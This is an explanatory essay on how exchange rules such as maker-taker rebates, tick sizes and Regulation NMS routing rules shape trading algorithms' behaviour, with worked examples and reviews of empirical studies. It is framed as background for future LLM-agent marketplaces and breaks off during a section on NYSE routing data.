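# How market rules shape the behaviour of trading algorithms, and what this predicts for markets of LLM agents

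## How order books and trading fees work, and how a rule can be shown to cause a behaviour

In April 2007 Chi-X, a new European share-trading platform, began paying traders a small sum whenever someone traded against an order they had left waiting there. Algorithms soon supplied the waiting orders. Menkveld (2013), in *High frequency trading and the new market makers*, found that a single algorithmic firm took part in 64.4% of the platform's trades in Dutch shares. In four out of five of its trades, the firm had posted the waiting order.

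An electronic exchange is a computer that applies fixed rules to offers to buy and sell. The rules determine which offer trades first, what a trade costs, how finely prices may vary and what participants can see. An incentive rule is any marketplace rule that changes what an action pays or costs, such as the payment on Chi-X. For about two decades, trading firms have written programs to profit from such rules, sometimes in ways the rule-makers had not foreseen, and exchanges and regulators have responded with more rules. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (Aldridge, 2026) describes how software agents built on large language models have begun to search for goods, negotiate over them and pay, with little or no human involvement. Anyone who builds a marketplace for these agents also has to choose incentive rules, so the history of trading algorithms is now relevant outside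 finance.

### A small order book

A limit order is an offer to buy or sell at a stated price or better. If nobody will trade at that price when the order arrives, it waits in the order book, which is the exchange's list of waiting limit orders. Suppose the book for one company's shares looks like this (the letters are traders, and the numbers are invented):

| Side | Price | Waiting orders, earliest first |
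|---|---|---|
| Sell | $10.02 | D: 300 shares |
| Sell | $10.01 | C: 200 shares |
| Buy | $10.00 | A: 100 shares, then B: 200 shares |
| Buy | $9.99 | E: 400 shares |

Anyone who wants to trade immediately can buy at $10.01 or sell at $10.00. The gap between those two prices, here one cent, is the spread. The midpoint, $10.005, is the usual estimate of what the share is worth at that moment.

Now a trader called F wants to sell 150 shares immediately. F sells 100 to A and then 50 to B, at $10.00 each, and B's order for the other 150 stays in the book. A and B are makers because they posted the waiting orders, and F is the taker because F traded against them. A traded before B because of price-time priority, under which orders at better prices trade first and, at equal prices, earlier orders trade first.

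The tick size is the smallest price step the exchange accepts, here one cent. A new buyer who wants to get ahead of B cannot bid $10.004, so they must either queue behind B at $10.00 or pay C's $10.01 and become a taker. Once the spread has shrunk to a single tick, makers can no longer compete by offering a better price, and the orders that arrived first trade first.

A has paid $10.00 a share for stock worth $10.005, a gain of half a cent a share, or half the spread. Suppose bad news then arrives that should lower the midpoint three cents, to $9.975, while B's remaining order still bids $10.00. That order is now a stale quote. Someone who reads the news before B can cancel will sell to B, leaving B 2.5 cents a share worse off (the half-cent gain less the three-cent fall). A maker's loss from trading with someone who knows more or reacts sooner is called adverse selection. B cannot choose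 which takers it trades with, so it can protect itself only by cancelling in time or demanding a wider spread from everybody. In the classic dealer models that Aldridge reviews, the spread compensates the dealer for this risk.

### How machines took over market making

Market makers are firms that make a business of keeping orders waiting on both sides of the book. Before 2005, people did most of this work in the United States, on the trading floor of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) and as competing dealers on Nasdaq. By the late 2000s, Aldridge writes, high-frequency traders had taken it over on most venues. A high-frequency trader (HFT) is a firm that trades on its own account, using algorithms that post, cancel and trade within milliseconds or less. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014) notes that the term has no precise legal definition. In 2010 the Securities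 and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, worked from a list of typical traits: very fast programs, very short holding periods, and ending the day owning almost nothing. It estimated that such firms accounted for at least half of US share trading.

Part of the reason is adverse selection. A maker who can update quotes faster is caught with a stale one less often. *Middlemen in Limit-Order Markets* (Jovanovic and Menkveld, 2010) argues that machines have their edge in "hard" information, meaning news that already comes as numbers, such as the level of the local index or an exchange rate. The same speed can also be used to pick off other people's stale quotes, so it isn't obvious in advance whether fast middlemen help. In the simplest version of the paper's model, where investors have no private news, the arrival of middlemen cuts the spread from 0.5 to 0.25 but lowers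 total welfare from 0.625 to 0.563, because some shares end up with middlemen who have no use for them. When one investor is better informed than the other, middlemen can raise welfare instead. A narrower spread therefore helps takers but doesn't show whether the market as a whole works better.

The other reason is competition between exchanges. When checking a price elsewhere meant a telephone call, traders gathered where other traders were, which made it very hard to start a new exchange. Computers made the check almost effortless. A new exchange still needed someone to post good prices on it, and low fees and fast systems drew the firms that could. *High Frequency Trading and the New-Market Makers* (Menkveld, 2010), an earlier version of the Chi-X study, follows this sequence month by month. Chi-X had 1–2% of trades in Dutch stocks at first. Its share jumped to double digits in August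 2007, when the big algorithmic firm began trading both there and on Euronext, the incumbent exchange. In the United States, the NYSE's share of trading in its own listed companies fell from 80% in 2005 to 25% in 2010.

### Regulation NMS

American stock trading is spread across many exchanges under one federal framework, Regulation NMS (for "national market system"), which the SEC adopted in 2005. Three of its rules matter most here. Rule 610 caps the access fee, which an exchange charges the taker, at 0.3 cents a share for most stocks. It also requires exchanges to keep their members from locking the market, which means displaying a bid on one exchange equal to the best offer on another. Rule 611 requires trading venues to have procedures that prevent trades at prices worse than the best quote displayed on another exchange. It protects only each exchange's best price and creates no queue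 across exchanges, so an order that has waited an hour on one exchange has no priority over an order that arrived a second ago at the same price on another. Rule 612 sets the tick size, which is one cent for shares priced at a dollar or more.

These limits still applied in December 2026, but all of them were under revision. In 2024 the SEC voted to cut the fee cap to 0.1 cents and introduce a half-cent tick for stocks with narrow spreads. The SEC estimated that the new tick would cover almost 1,800 stocks and 66% of share volume, according to Davis Polk's *Reg NMS resized*. In June 2026 the SEC's *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026) delayed both changes until November 2027. On the same day, the SEC proposed repealing Rule 611 and the ban on locked markets in *The Trade-Through Rule and Locked and Crossed Markets Provisions of Regulation NMS* (2026). An SEC official quoted in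 Gayed's *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026) said a decision is likely in the first quarter of 2027.

### What a maker earns on a share

One line of accounting connects all these rules to what algorithms do:

**maker's profit per share = half-spread + rebate − adverse-selection loss − (messages per share traded × price per message)**

The rebate is the payment an exchange makes to the maker when the maker's waiting order trades. Messages are instructions to enter, change or cancel orders, and most never lead to a trade.

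Take the one-cent spread from the order book above, so that the half-spread is 0.5 cents, and a rebate of 0.25 cents. Suppose one trade in five comes just before a three-cent move against the maker, as B's did, and the other four come before no move at all. The adverse-selection loss then averages 0.6 cents a share. All of these numbers are illustrative, in cents per share:

| Rules | Half-spread | Rebate | Adverse selection | Messages | Profit |
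|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebate, free messages | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.60 | 0 | **0.15** |
| No rebate, free messages | 0.50 | 0 | −0.60 | 0 | **−0.10** |
| Rebate, 20 messages per share at 0.01 each | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.60 | −0.20 | **−0.05** |

The trader, the program and the news are the same in every row. A difference of a quarter of a cent determines whether posting orders makes or loses money, and so does a charge of a hundredth of a cent per message if the strategy needs enough messages. The tick size affects the half-spread, and a rebate affects the term after it. Priority rules and speed mainly affect adverse selection, because they affect who can cancel before the bad trade arrives.

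Changing one of these terms affects the others. Without the rebate, makers would try to recover the missing quarter-cent by quoting a wider spread, while competition among makers who receive it should narrow the spread. The one-cent tick limits both adjustments. Widening the spread from one cent to two raises the half-spread by half a cent, twice the lost rebate. The spread can't go below one cent, so makers at the front of the queue can keep some of the rebate.

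Menkveld calculated a version of this line for the firm on Chi-X and Euronext, using 200 days of trading in Dutch shares. Per trade, the firm earned €1.55 on the spread after fees and rebates and lost €0.68 because prices moved against the shares it was holding, which left €0.88 after rounding. (The €0.68 covers slightly more than adverse selection, since a maker sometimes accepts a poor price to get rid of an unwanted position.) The rebate on Chi-X was 0.002% of the trade's value, or about €0.31 on an average-sized trade there, so it was a substantial part of the margin. Posting and cancelling orders was free.

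The €0.68 is a loss on price moves, whereas a firm that lived by picking off stale quotes would have profited from those moves and paid the spread. This firm earned the spread and lost on price moves in every stock in the sample, although it did make €0.45 a trade on positions it held for less than five seconds. Those results are what we would expect from a traditional market maker. However, they come from one firm, in months when it had a new market largely to itself, and Menkveld interprets its high profit as the return on a risky entry, which later competitors would probably reduce.

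### What counts as an unintended strategy

An unintended strategy is a way of trading that a rule makes profitable although the rule's designers did not aim to encourage it. At least most of the firm's trading on Chi-X doesn't qualify, however fast or profitable it was, because the platform wanted waiting orders, paid for them and got them.

The definition of an unintended strategy excludes software faults. If a coding error makes a program send the same order ten thousand times, its owner usually loses money and repairs the program, and changing the fee schedule would not have fixed the error. The definition also excludes fraud that would be profitable under any market rules, such as a broker stealing from clients' accounts. Some unlawful conduct does depend on a market rule. For example, posting orders one means to cancel in order to mislead others only works where others can see the order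 book. Whether conduct is lawful is a separate question from whether its profit comes from an incentive rule, so the same conduct can be both unlawful and an unintended strategy.

Orders that refuse the best price are a clearer case. One goal of Regulation NMS was to encourage traders to display good quotes. Li, Ye and Zheng (2023), in *Refusing the best price?*, used confidential NYSE records from January 2010 to March 2011 to look at orders carrying a "do-not-ship" instruction, which tells the exchange to cancel the order if it would otherwise have to send it to another exchange. A maker's order that would lock the market faced exactly that fate. Sent elsewhere, it paid a routing fee of 0.30 cents a share when its owner had hoped to collect a rebate of 0.10 cents. So a rule written to bring quotes into the open made it worthwhile to cancel some of them. (The NYSE offered the do-not-ship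 instruction deliberately, of course. "Unintended" refers to the SEC's purpose in writing the rule, and a strategy can be a surprise to the regulator and a product to the exchange.)

### How to tell that the rule did it

A rule can make a behaviour profitable without having caused it. Jones (2013), in *What do we know about high-frequency trading?*, notes that high-frequency trading grew sharply over the preceding decade while trading costs fell steadily, but much else changed in those years, so the two trends alone don't show that one caused the other. He finds the most helpful studies are those that isolate a particular change in market structure.

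Good evidence that a rule caused a behaviour has up to three parts: the behaviour should appear or grow when the rule changes, grow more in stocks that the rule affects more, and shrink when the rule is reversed. Timing alone is weak evidence, because something else may have happened in the same month. A rival explanation is much less likely to fit the pattern across stocks as well, and less likely still if the behaviour also shrinks after the reversal.

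The usual method is difference-in-differences. A researcher compares a group affected by the rule change with a similar group that was not, measuring both before and after the change. Other events during that period should have affected both groups equally, so subtracting the unaffected group's change from the affected group's change gives an estimate of the rule's effect. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which researchers cannot check directly.

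Chi-X provides an example, because it began trading Dutch shares in April 2007 and Belgian shares a year later, while Euronext traded both under the same rules. Jovanovic and Menkveld compared the first 77 trading days of 2007 with the first 77 of 2008. The spread on Dutch shares did not change, but the spread on Belgian shares rose by 35% as both countries' shares became far more volatile. Using the Belgian shares as a guide to what would have happened without Chi-X, they estimated that it lowered Dutch spreads by 35%, or by 29% after allowing for the smaller number of shares on offer at the best price. By the same comparison, trading volume fell by 13%.

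The two economists caution in this draft that Chi-X chose when to start and which country to start with. If it picked Dutch shares because their spreads and volumes were unusually high that spring, both would have fallen anyway. The comparison also cannot separate the rebate's effect from those of free cancellation, a faster system and a big algorithmic market maker, because Dutch shares got all four at about the same time. Menkveld's month-by-month record helps a little, since spreads fell only after the market maker arrived, not when the fee schedule was introduced. On 24 and 31 December 2007 the market maker was nearly absent and Chi-X's market share dropped almost to zero, yet spreads did not go back up, which suggests that other market makers had followed it by then.

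Li and colleagues come much closer to isolating one rule. The NYSE raised its rebate from 0.10 to 0.13 cents a share in May 2010 and to 0.15 cents in January 2011, while the routing fee stayed at 0.30 cents. The cost of having an order routed to another exchange instead of earning the rebate on the NYSE therefore rose from 0.40 to 0.43 to 0.45 cents a share. Use of the do-not-ship instruction rose by 2.28 percentage points after the first increase and by 1.22 points after the second. Every stock in the sample got the same new rebate, so there was no control group, and the study instead compared stocks for which the change mattered more with stocks for which it mattered less. A rebate change matters more when the spread is narrow, because the maker earns less from the spread. After the first change, do-not-ship orders gained 2.62 percentage points more market share in the third of stocks with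 the narrowest spreads than in the third with the widest. After the second, the difference was 2.55 points.

This is strong evidence that fees drive the refusals, because the behaviour changed in the predicted direction both times, and changed most where the arithmetic implied it would. Orders that refused routing made up 57% of NYSE trading volume, but two rebate increases of a few hundredths of a cent cannot establish how much of that volume would disappear if rebates were abolished. The study also could not test whether the behaviour reverses when rebates are cut, because the NYSE only raised the rebate during those months.

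The SEC now holds that Rule 611 contributed to a proliferation of exchanges, whose number has grown from eight in 2005 to 17. The agency also points out that a rule meant to reward displayed orders has coexisted with a steady rise in hidden ones. On the median exchange, hidden orders accounted for 16.0% of stock volume in early 2015 and 30.7% in the second quarter of 2025. The first claim is plausible, since a rule that forces traders to respect every exchange's quote gives small exchanges a reason to exist. But the rule was in force, essentially unchanged, throughout that decade, so the growth in hidden trading cannot be a response to a change in it. Trading also fragmented in Europe, which has no rule obliging exchanges to send orders to one another. The London Stock Exchange's market share fell from about 30% to about 20% between 2008 and 2010, and by 2011 Chi-X was the largest share-trading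 venue on the continent. Rule 611 may well have added exchanges in America, but trading would probably have fragmented to some degree without it.

Repeal would allow the missing test of whether removing the rule reverses the behaviour. If Li and colleagues are right, makers should use do-not-ship instructions less once exchanges may display orders that lock the market, with the largest drop in stocks with narrow spreads. However, Gayed reports that the SEC's staff plan to make recommendations on the fee cap and the tick size "coincident with any change to Rule 611". If the agency changes all of them on the same date, a fall in refused orders will have several possible causes.

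## Fees and rebates paid for posting orders

Makers on the NYSE refused to let their orders be routed elsewhere, to protect a rebate of 0.10 to 0.15 cents a share. Such small amounts add up to large totals, and in 2012 Nasdaq collected $976 million in trading fees and paid out $854 million in rebates (O'Donoghue, 2015, *The Effect of Maker-Taker Fees on Investor Order Choice and Execution Quality*). It kept $122 million, and the rest moved from one group of its customers to another.

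Under maker-taker pricing, takers pay a fee and makers receive a rebate. *Trading Fees and Intermarket Competition* (Panayides, Rindi and Werner, 2017) traces this arrangement to Island, an electronic trading platform that adopted it in the late 1990s to compete with the established exchanges. Rivals copied Island, and by the mid-2000s maker-taker pricing was standard in the United States. The SEC imposed the 0.30-cent cap in 2005 because it was worried that access fees were escalating. Some exchanges instead charge the maker and pay the taker, which traders call taker-maker or inverted pricing. *Can maker-taker fees prevent algorithmic cooperation in market making?* (2022) counts seven US exchanges with maker-taker pricing, four with inverted pricing, and two that pay no rebates and charge either a flat fee or nothing.

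### What the quoted spread leaves out

Suppose the best bid is $10.00, the best offer is $10.01, the access fee is 0.30 cents a share and the rebate is 0.25 cents a share. A taker who buys a share and then sells it at unchanged quotes pays $10.013 and gets back $9.997, a loss of 1.6 cents, although the quoted spread is only 1 cent. A maker on the other side of both trades buys at a net $9.9975 and sells at a net $10.0125, a gain of 1.5 cents before adverse selection. The exchange keeps the remaining 0.1 cents, 0.05 cents from each trade.

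The table compares this schedule with two others that give the exchange the same revenue. The figures are in cents per share for a purchase and a sale, and the quoted spread is one cent under all three.

| Fee schedule | Taker's cost | Maker's gain | Exchange keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker-taker: taker pays 0.30, maker gets 0.25 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| No rebate: taker pays 0.05 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
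| Inverted: maker pays 0.30, taker gets 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

### Why the split might not matter

The table holds quotes fixed, which is a strong assumption because a maker who receives a rebate can afford to quote a better price. Angel, Harris and Spatt argued in 2011 that quotes would adjust until they cancelled the rebate, and Colliard and Foucault proved a version of this in 2012. According to the summary of this result in *Optimal Market Access Pricing* (Riccó, Rindi and Seppi, 2021), the split of fees between makers and takers has no effect on the spread net of fees in a competitive market where prices can take any value.

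The arithmetic is short. Call the half-spread a maker would need to break even without a rebate the break-even half-spread. If makers compete away any excess profit, the quoted half-spread falls until it equals the break-even half-spread minus the rebate. Then:

**taker's cost per share = quoted half-spread + taker fee = break-even half-spread + (taker fee − rebate)**

The exchange keeps the difference between the taker's fee and the maker's rebate. Suppose makers need 0.75 cents to break even. With a rebate of 0.25 cents, they quote a half-spread of 0.50 cents, and the taker pays 0.80 cents, including a fee of 0.30 cents. If the exchange abolishes the rebate and cuts the fee to 0.05 cents, makers widen the half-spread to 0.75 cents and the taker still pays 0.80 cents. The quoted spread rises from 1.0 to 1.5 cents, but makers, takers and the exchange are no better or worse off.

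Colliard and Foucault's proof doesn't need perfect competition. Malinova and Park (2015), in *Subsidizing Liquidity*, describe the mechanism, in which a higher taker fee leads some takers to post orders instead. Each posted order then becomes less likely to trade, so the people posting improve their prices to attract the remaining takers.

All of this assumes the spread can settle at 1.5 cents, which a one-cent tick doesn't allow. Without the rebate, makers in the example would have to choose between a one-cent spread, at which they lose money, and a two-cent spread, at which the taker pays 1.05 cents instead of 0.80. In a heavily traded share, makers might need only 0.40 cents to break even. The half-spread can't fall below 0.50 cents, so they already make a small profit, and a rebate of 0.25 cents adds to it without lowering the price. Makers can't compete by narrowing the spread, so they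 compete for a place in the queue, often through speed.

Fees also matter when the person choosing the order doesn't pay them directly. Many investors pay their broker a flat commission, while the broker pays the fees and collects the rebates. *Maker-Taker Fees and Informed Trading in a Low-Latency Limit Order Market* (Brolley and Malinova, 2012) models such investors. In the model, a larger rebate narrows the quoted spread, and since these investors don't directly face the higher taker fee, taking becomes more attractive than posting. The split of the total fee between maker and taker has an economic effect only when some investors pay the average fee instead of their own.

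### Harvesting rebates and jumping queues

Rebate harvesting means posting orders on both sides of the book to collect the rebate on each. In the example above, a firm that buys at $10.00 and later sells at $10.00 earns no spread but collects half a cent in rebates. Panayides and colleagues describe high-frequency traders who built strategies on these rebates, and cite Menkveld's finding that rebates can make up a significant fraction of such a firm's profit. For the firm Menkveld studied, the rebate on an average Chi-X trade was about a third of the profit on an average trade. This comparison is rough because the profit covers trades on two exchanges and Chi-X paid rebates only for posted orders. On those figures, the firm would still have made money without the rebate if its trades and quotes had stayed the same.

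A fee change in Europe gives some evidence of how many traders care about rebates. In January 2013 BATS Europe abolished the rebate on one of its two trading platforms and halved the taker fee there. The platform should have lost trading if most traders were chasing rebates, and gained it if most cared about taker fees. Panayides and colleagues found that its market share and trading conditions got worse in large companies' shares and better in small companies' shares. The pattern was reversed at Turquoise, a competitor that did not change its fees.

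They interpret this as a sign that rebate-seeking high-frequency traders concentrate in large stocks, though they could not observe those firms directly. Turquoise showed the opposite pattern, which makes a general shift in the market an unlikely explanation. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fee split, because BATS also raised the net amount it kept per trade by half.

Rebates may have encouraged high-frequency trading, and high-frequency trading may partly explain why exchanges pay rebates. *Optimal make-take fees for market making regulation* (2018) quotes a 2010 SEC statement that rebates and fast exchange systems had helped create a new kind of professional market maker. In Riccó and colleagues' basic model, an exchange has little reason to subsidise trading in busy stocks, where investors already have plenty to gain from trading, yet real exchanges pay rebates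 on those stocks. When they add high-frequency traders to the model, rebates become profitable for the exchange in more kinds of market.

Whether posting orders to collect rebates counts as an unintended strategy depends on the stock. Chi-X paid rebates to attract waiting orders, and it got them. But in a stock whose spread is already at the one-cent minimum, a rebate may do little more than lengthen the queue.

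Traders can get ahead of that queue by posting on an inverted exchange. Suppose a maker-taker exchange and an inverted exchange both display a bid of $10.00. After fees and rebates, a seller receives $9.997 on the first and $10.0025 on the second, so a seller who pays their own fees goes to the inverted exchange. The buyer waiting there pays a net $10.003, in effect bidding a price that the tick size doesn't allow. Rule 611 permits this because the two displayed prices are equal.

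Battalio, Corwin and Jennings (2016), in *Can Brokers Have It All?*, call this gain in queue priority an important advantage of inverted exchanges. They also note that most trades still took place on exchanges with the standard schedule, which suggests that moving up the queue is only sometimes worth the fee.

### Brokers who follow the rebate

The same preference for cheap exchanges puts orders posted on expensive exchanges at a disadvantage. Two buyers might each bid $10.00 on exchanges with different taker fees. If a well-informed seller fills both bids with a large block and the price then falls, both buyers lose. If a small seller arrives and the price then rises, only the buyer on the cheaper exchange has bought the share. The buyer on the expensive exchange therefore gets the bad trades but misses some of the good ones. A trader who receives the rebate can decide whether it is enough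 compensation, but a customer who pays a flat commission gets the worse trade while the broker keeps the rebate.

Battalio and colleagues examined the mandatory routing reports of ten well-known retail brokers for the last quarter of 2012. Four appeared to choose where to send orders based on the payments they would receive. They sold their customers' market orders (orders to trade immediately) to outside market makers, and sent limit orders only to market makers or to the exchanges with the highest rebates and taker fees. O'Donoghue reports that TD Ameritrade, a big online broker, earned $236 million in its 2013 fiscal year from rebates and market makers' payments for orders, though the company did not give separate figures for the two.

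To find out whether customers lose from such routing, Battalio and colleagues obtained order records from a large investment bank that often displayed identical limit orders on several exchanges at once. They compared pairs of orders placed for the same share at the same price and time, but on exchanges with different fees. In nearly every comparison between exchanges, the order on the low-fee exchange more often traded first or was the only one to trade. It also did better on the realized spread, which compares the trade price with the midpoint five minutes later to show whether the price moved against the maker.

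This is good evidence that the exchange matters, because the pairing holds the stock and the market conditions constant. The bank's software had chosen when to post on several exchanges at once, so those moments may not be typical. A broader set of public trade data showed the same negative relation between rebates and the quality of limit-order execution. But neither dataset contains the four brokers' own customer orders, so the study doesn't measure what those customers lost. Routing reports also can't establish motive, which matters legally because the rules governing brokers forbid them to let payments interfere with getting customers the best execution.

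### Toronto adds a rebate

A fee change at the Toronto Stock Exchange came close to an experimental test of the neutrality argument. Until October 2005, takers paid 2 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of a trade's value and makers paid nothing. On 1 October, the exchange introduced a taker fee of 0.40 cents a share and a maker rebate of 0.275 cents, but only for companies whose shares also traded on Nasdaq or the American Stock Exchange. Other companies stayed on the old system, at a lower rate of 1.8 basis points, until July 2006.

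Malinova and Park matched each of 65 affected companies with an unaffected one of similar share price, size and competition among makers, and compared the two months before the change with the two months after. They also looked separately at the 22 affected companies with share prices closest to $6.875. Toronto now kept a flat 0.125 cents a share on affected stocks, while its fee on the others was still a percentage of the share price, and the two fees are equal at $6.875. For these 22 companies, the change therefore altered the split between makers and takers but barely changed Toronto's net fee.

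In those 22 stocks the effective spread, which is twice the gap between the trade price and the midpoint at the time, fell by 11 basis points. A rebate of 0.275 cents is 4 basis points of a $6.875 share, so makers who passed on all of it on both sides of the book would have narrowed the spread by 8 basis points. After adding the taker fee, Malinova and Park found no change in what takers paid, but takers' costs rose in the stocks where Toronto's net fee had gone up. Both results fit Colliard and Foucault's prediction, and the comparison with matched companies makes it unlikely that something else in the market that autumn caused them.

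Traders still changed their behaviour. Market orders became a larger share of all orders, and each one moved the price less, a sign that makers faced less adverse selection. Malinova and Park identified 337 of the 2,833 trading accounts as probably retail, and these posted less and took more after the change. A plausible explanation is that these customers paid flat commissions, so they saw a narrower spread and no fee, but the study could not confirm this because it did not observe commissions.

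### Nasdaq takes one away

Ten years later, Nasdaq ran the opposite experiment to test whether its fees were driving trades away to private venues that display no quotes. On 2 February 2015 it began a four-month trial in 14 heavily traded stocks, cutting the taker fee from 0.30 to 0.05 cents a share and the rebate from about 0.29 to 0.04 cents. Nasdaq kept the difference of 0.01 cents a share before, during and after the trial.

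Yiping Lin, Peter Swan and Frederick Harris later compared the 14 stocks with a matched group, using Nasdaq's own trader-level records. UNSW BusinessThink's *Stock exchange rebates*, an article from Swan's university, reports that Nasdaq's market share fell by 10%. Makers posted far fewer limit orders there, and the chance that a posted order would trade rose from 3.65% to 14.86%. Including fees, small orders cost takers less, but the book became so thin that large orders cost much more.

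Under the neutrality argument, takers' costs should not have changed, because Nasdaq's net fee did not. The tick size most likely explains the different result. If the spread in a very liquid stock is one cent both before and after the cut, the taker's round-trip cost falls from 1.6 cents to 1.1, and makers' profits fall by the amount of the lost rebate. Makers then post fewer orders, so the queue shrinks. In Toronto's fee-neutral stocks, the average market order outside the retail group moved prices by 55 basis points, which is well over a cent on a $6.875 share, so spreads there probably had more room to adjust. No one has tested this explanation across the two experiments, which differ in country, decade and type of stock.

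The Nasdaq trial probably overstates how much depth the whole market would lose if every exchange cut rebates at once. Nasdaq cut its rebate alone, so a maker could still earn the old rebate by posting the same order on a rival exchange. Some of the orders that disappeared from Nasdaq must have moved to its rivals.

O'Donoghue's larger study covers 4,236 American stocks on nine exchanges from March 2009 to December 2011. When an exchange raised its fee and rebate together and kept its own margin constant, quoted spreads narrowed, as in Toronto. The number of shares in customers' orders fell, both for orders that took and for those that waited. Limit orders became more likely to trade as rebates rose, the opposite of the Nasdaq result. However, the Nasdaq cut also made that exchange cheap for takers, which would send more of them there first, as in the horse races. The Toronto and Nasdaq results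 are stronger evidence of cause and effect, because the exchanges in O'Donoghue's sample chose when to change their fees and there was no trial group.

### The case for rebates

Defenders of rebates say they narrow spreads, deepen the book and help new exchanges compete. The data support most of this. Quoted spreads narrowed in Toronto and in O'Donoghue's sample, and depth rose in Toronto and collapsed on Nasdaq when the rebate ended. However, a taker gains nothing from a narrower quoted spread if fees cancel the saving, as they did in Toronto's fee-neutral stocks. A customer on a flat commission can gain, unless the broker raises the commission to cover the fee. O'Donoghue's model predicts that brokers will do this, but he had no commission data to test the prediction.

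Extra depth is more clearly useful, mainly to institutions with large orders to fill. Based on the Nasdaq results, Lin, Swan and Harris favour letting exchanges charge higher fees and pay higher rebates, so that big investors can choose a deep but expensive exchange and small investors a cheaper, shallower one. This works for investors who choose their own exchange, but less well for customers whose broker chooses for them and keeps the rebate.

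The welfare models favour rebates more than most critics do, but only under certain conditions. In Brolley and Malinova's model, a larger rebate raises total gains from trade because posted orders are more likely to be filled, although some investors stop trading. Riccó and colleagues find that a planner who cared only about total welfare would always pay rebates to one side. In their model, a profit-seeking exchange's rebates help when investors have little to gain from trading and do harm when they have more to gain. With high-frequency traders added, the exchange's rebates raise total welfare, but ordinary investors benefit only if they are compensated out of the gains.

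Malinova and Park compared total trading costs, including fees and rebates, across groups of traders in the Canadian data. They found no evidence that the change had shifted costs from one group to another, which gives little support to the common accusation, made in Canadian newspapers, that small investors were paying for the rebates. The data end two months after the change, so a slower shift, for instance through commissions, remains possible.

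### Where the American fee cap stands

Gensler (2024), then chair of the SEC, presented the agency's cut in the fee cap to 0.10 cents as a companion to the half-cent tick and a response to years of complaints that fees distorted the market. The half-cent tick would apply only to stocks with an average quoted spread of 1.5 cents or less, while the lower cap would apply to all stocks. The cap doesn't directly limit rebates, but exchanges pay rebates out of fees. In *Road to Implementation* (2025), the exchange MEMX expects rebates to fall with the cap and traders to change their behaviour as a result.

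The exchange operator Cboe and other petitioners challenged the changes in court, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against them on 14 October 2025. The SEC then postponed both changes twice, first to November 2026 and then to November 2027. It said the second delay was needed because the industry already had too many system changes to make in 2026. A less prominent part of the 2024 package, which was not delayed, requires exchanges to set fees and rebates so that traders can work them out at the time of the trade.

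The lower cap may never apply in its 2024 form. On the day of the second postponement, the SEC's new chairman, Atkins, told his staff to review the fee cap and the tick size by the end of the year and to consider changing them (*Statement Regarding Minimum Pricing Increments And Access Fee Caps*, 2026). Gayed reported that the staff's recommendations will accompany any change to Rule 611. The SEC has not yet taken a position on MEMX's request to set a cap of 0.15 cents in half-cent stocks and keep the old cap for most others.

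MEMX's figure of 0.15 cents is 30% of a half-cent tick, the same proportion as the present cap on a one-cent tick. Riccó and colleagues show that if the cap shrinks in proportion to the tick, the exchange's best fee schedule does too, so MEMX's version would largely preserve today's incentives on a smaller scale. A cap of 0.10 cents, which is 20% of the new tick and only 10% of the old one, would noticeably change what makers earn. If the spread stayed at one cent and the exchange kept its margin, the taker's round trip in the opening example would cost 1.2 cents under that cap instead of 1.6.

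The plan's cap limits what exchanges charge takers but not what inverted exchanges charge makers, although those charges have typically stayed at or below 0.30 cents. If the 0.10-cent cap takes effect and an inverted exchange keeps its present schedule, a seller who takes a bid there instead of an equal bid on a maker-taker exchange would gain 0.35 cents a share, down from 0.55 today. In a stock with the new half-cent tick, that is 70% of a tick, compared with 55% of a one-cent tick now. Paying to jump the queue could therefore become more attractive in the stocks where queues are longest.

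## Order types built around fees and routing rules

The routing rules in Regulation NMS can send an order to an exchange the trader didn't choose, and the trader then pays that exchange's fees. Trading firms wanted to prevent this, so exchanges created order types that let them refuse routing. By 2014 US stock exchanges offered 133 order types, according to a count by Mackintosh that Li and colleagues cite, and exchanges had designed most of them for this purpose after Regulation NMS came in. The count overstates the variety, because exchanges give similar instructions different names. For example, an order with an instruction to lower a bid so that it no longer matches an offer on a rival exchange is called a "non-routable limit order" on the NYSE, a "Price to Display" order at Nasdaq and a "Price Sliding" order at Cboe.

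### A bid that locks the market

Regulation NMS compares quotes before fees. The national best bid is the highest bid that any exchange displays, and the national best offer is the lowest offer. Ignoring fees keeps the comparison simple, since an exchange often charges customers different amounts depending on how much they trade. The regulation also bans locked markets, in which one exchange displays a bid of, say, $5.00 and another displays an offer at the same price. The ban looks sensible, because the buyer and seller seem to agree on a price but have not traded, and the SEC worried in 2005 that this would confuse people.

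Li and colleagues use the NYSE's fees in January 2010 to show how the two rules interact. The NYSE's best bid is $4.99 and its best offer is $5.01, while Nasdaq displays an offer of $5.00. A market maker sends the NYSE an order to buy at $5.00.

1. Nobody on the NYSE is selling at $5.00, so the order cannot trade there. The market maker wants it to wait as the new best bid and earn a rebate of 0.10 cents a share when somebody sells to it.
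2. The NYSE may not display the bid, because it would lock Nasdaq's offer.
3. Unless told otherwise, the NYSE sends the order to Nasdaq, where it buys at $5.00 as a taker. The NYSE charges the market maker 0.30 cents a share to cover Nasdaq's access fee.

The market maker hoped to pay $4.999 after fees but instead pays $5.003, which is 0.40 cents more, even though the price before fees is the same.

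The bid and the offer look equal only because the best price leaves out fees. If Nasdaq pays makers a rebate of, say, 0.25 cents, the seller waiting on Nasdaq expects a net $5.0025, which is 0.35 cents more than the buyer on the NYSE expects to pay. Each wants the other to be the taker. Without fees and rebates, someone willing to pay $5.00 would have little reason to turn down an offer at $5.00.

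A do-not-ship instruction avoids the fee because the NYSE cancels the order. The market maker then has to send a new order and may lose a place in the queue.

### What the NYSE's records show

Li and colleagues had records of every message that traders sent to the NYSE for 109 stocks. Public data omit the orders that matter here, which are those that an exchange cancels on arrival or routes elsewhere.

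They found that 62% of routings gave the trader the same price before fees and a worse one after. All of these came from the ban on locked markets, which accounted for 69% of routings. Rule 611, the better-known routing rule, accounted for the other 31%, and each of those improved the price by at least a cent, which is more than any difference in fees. A few routings under the ban also got a better price, because the incoming bid was higher than another exchange's offer rather than equal to it.

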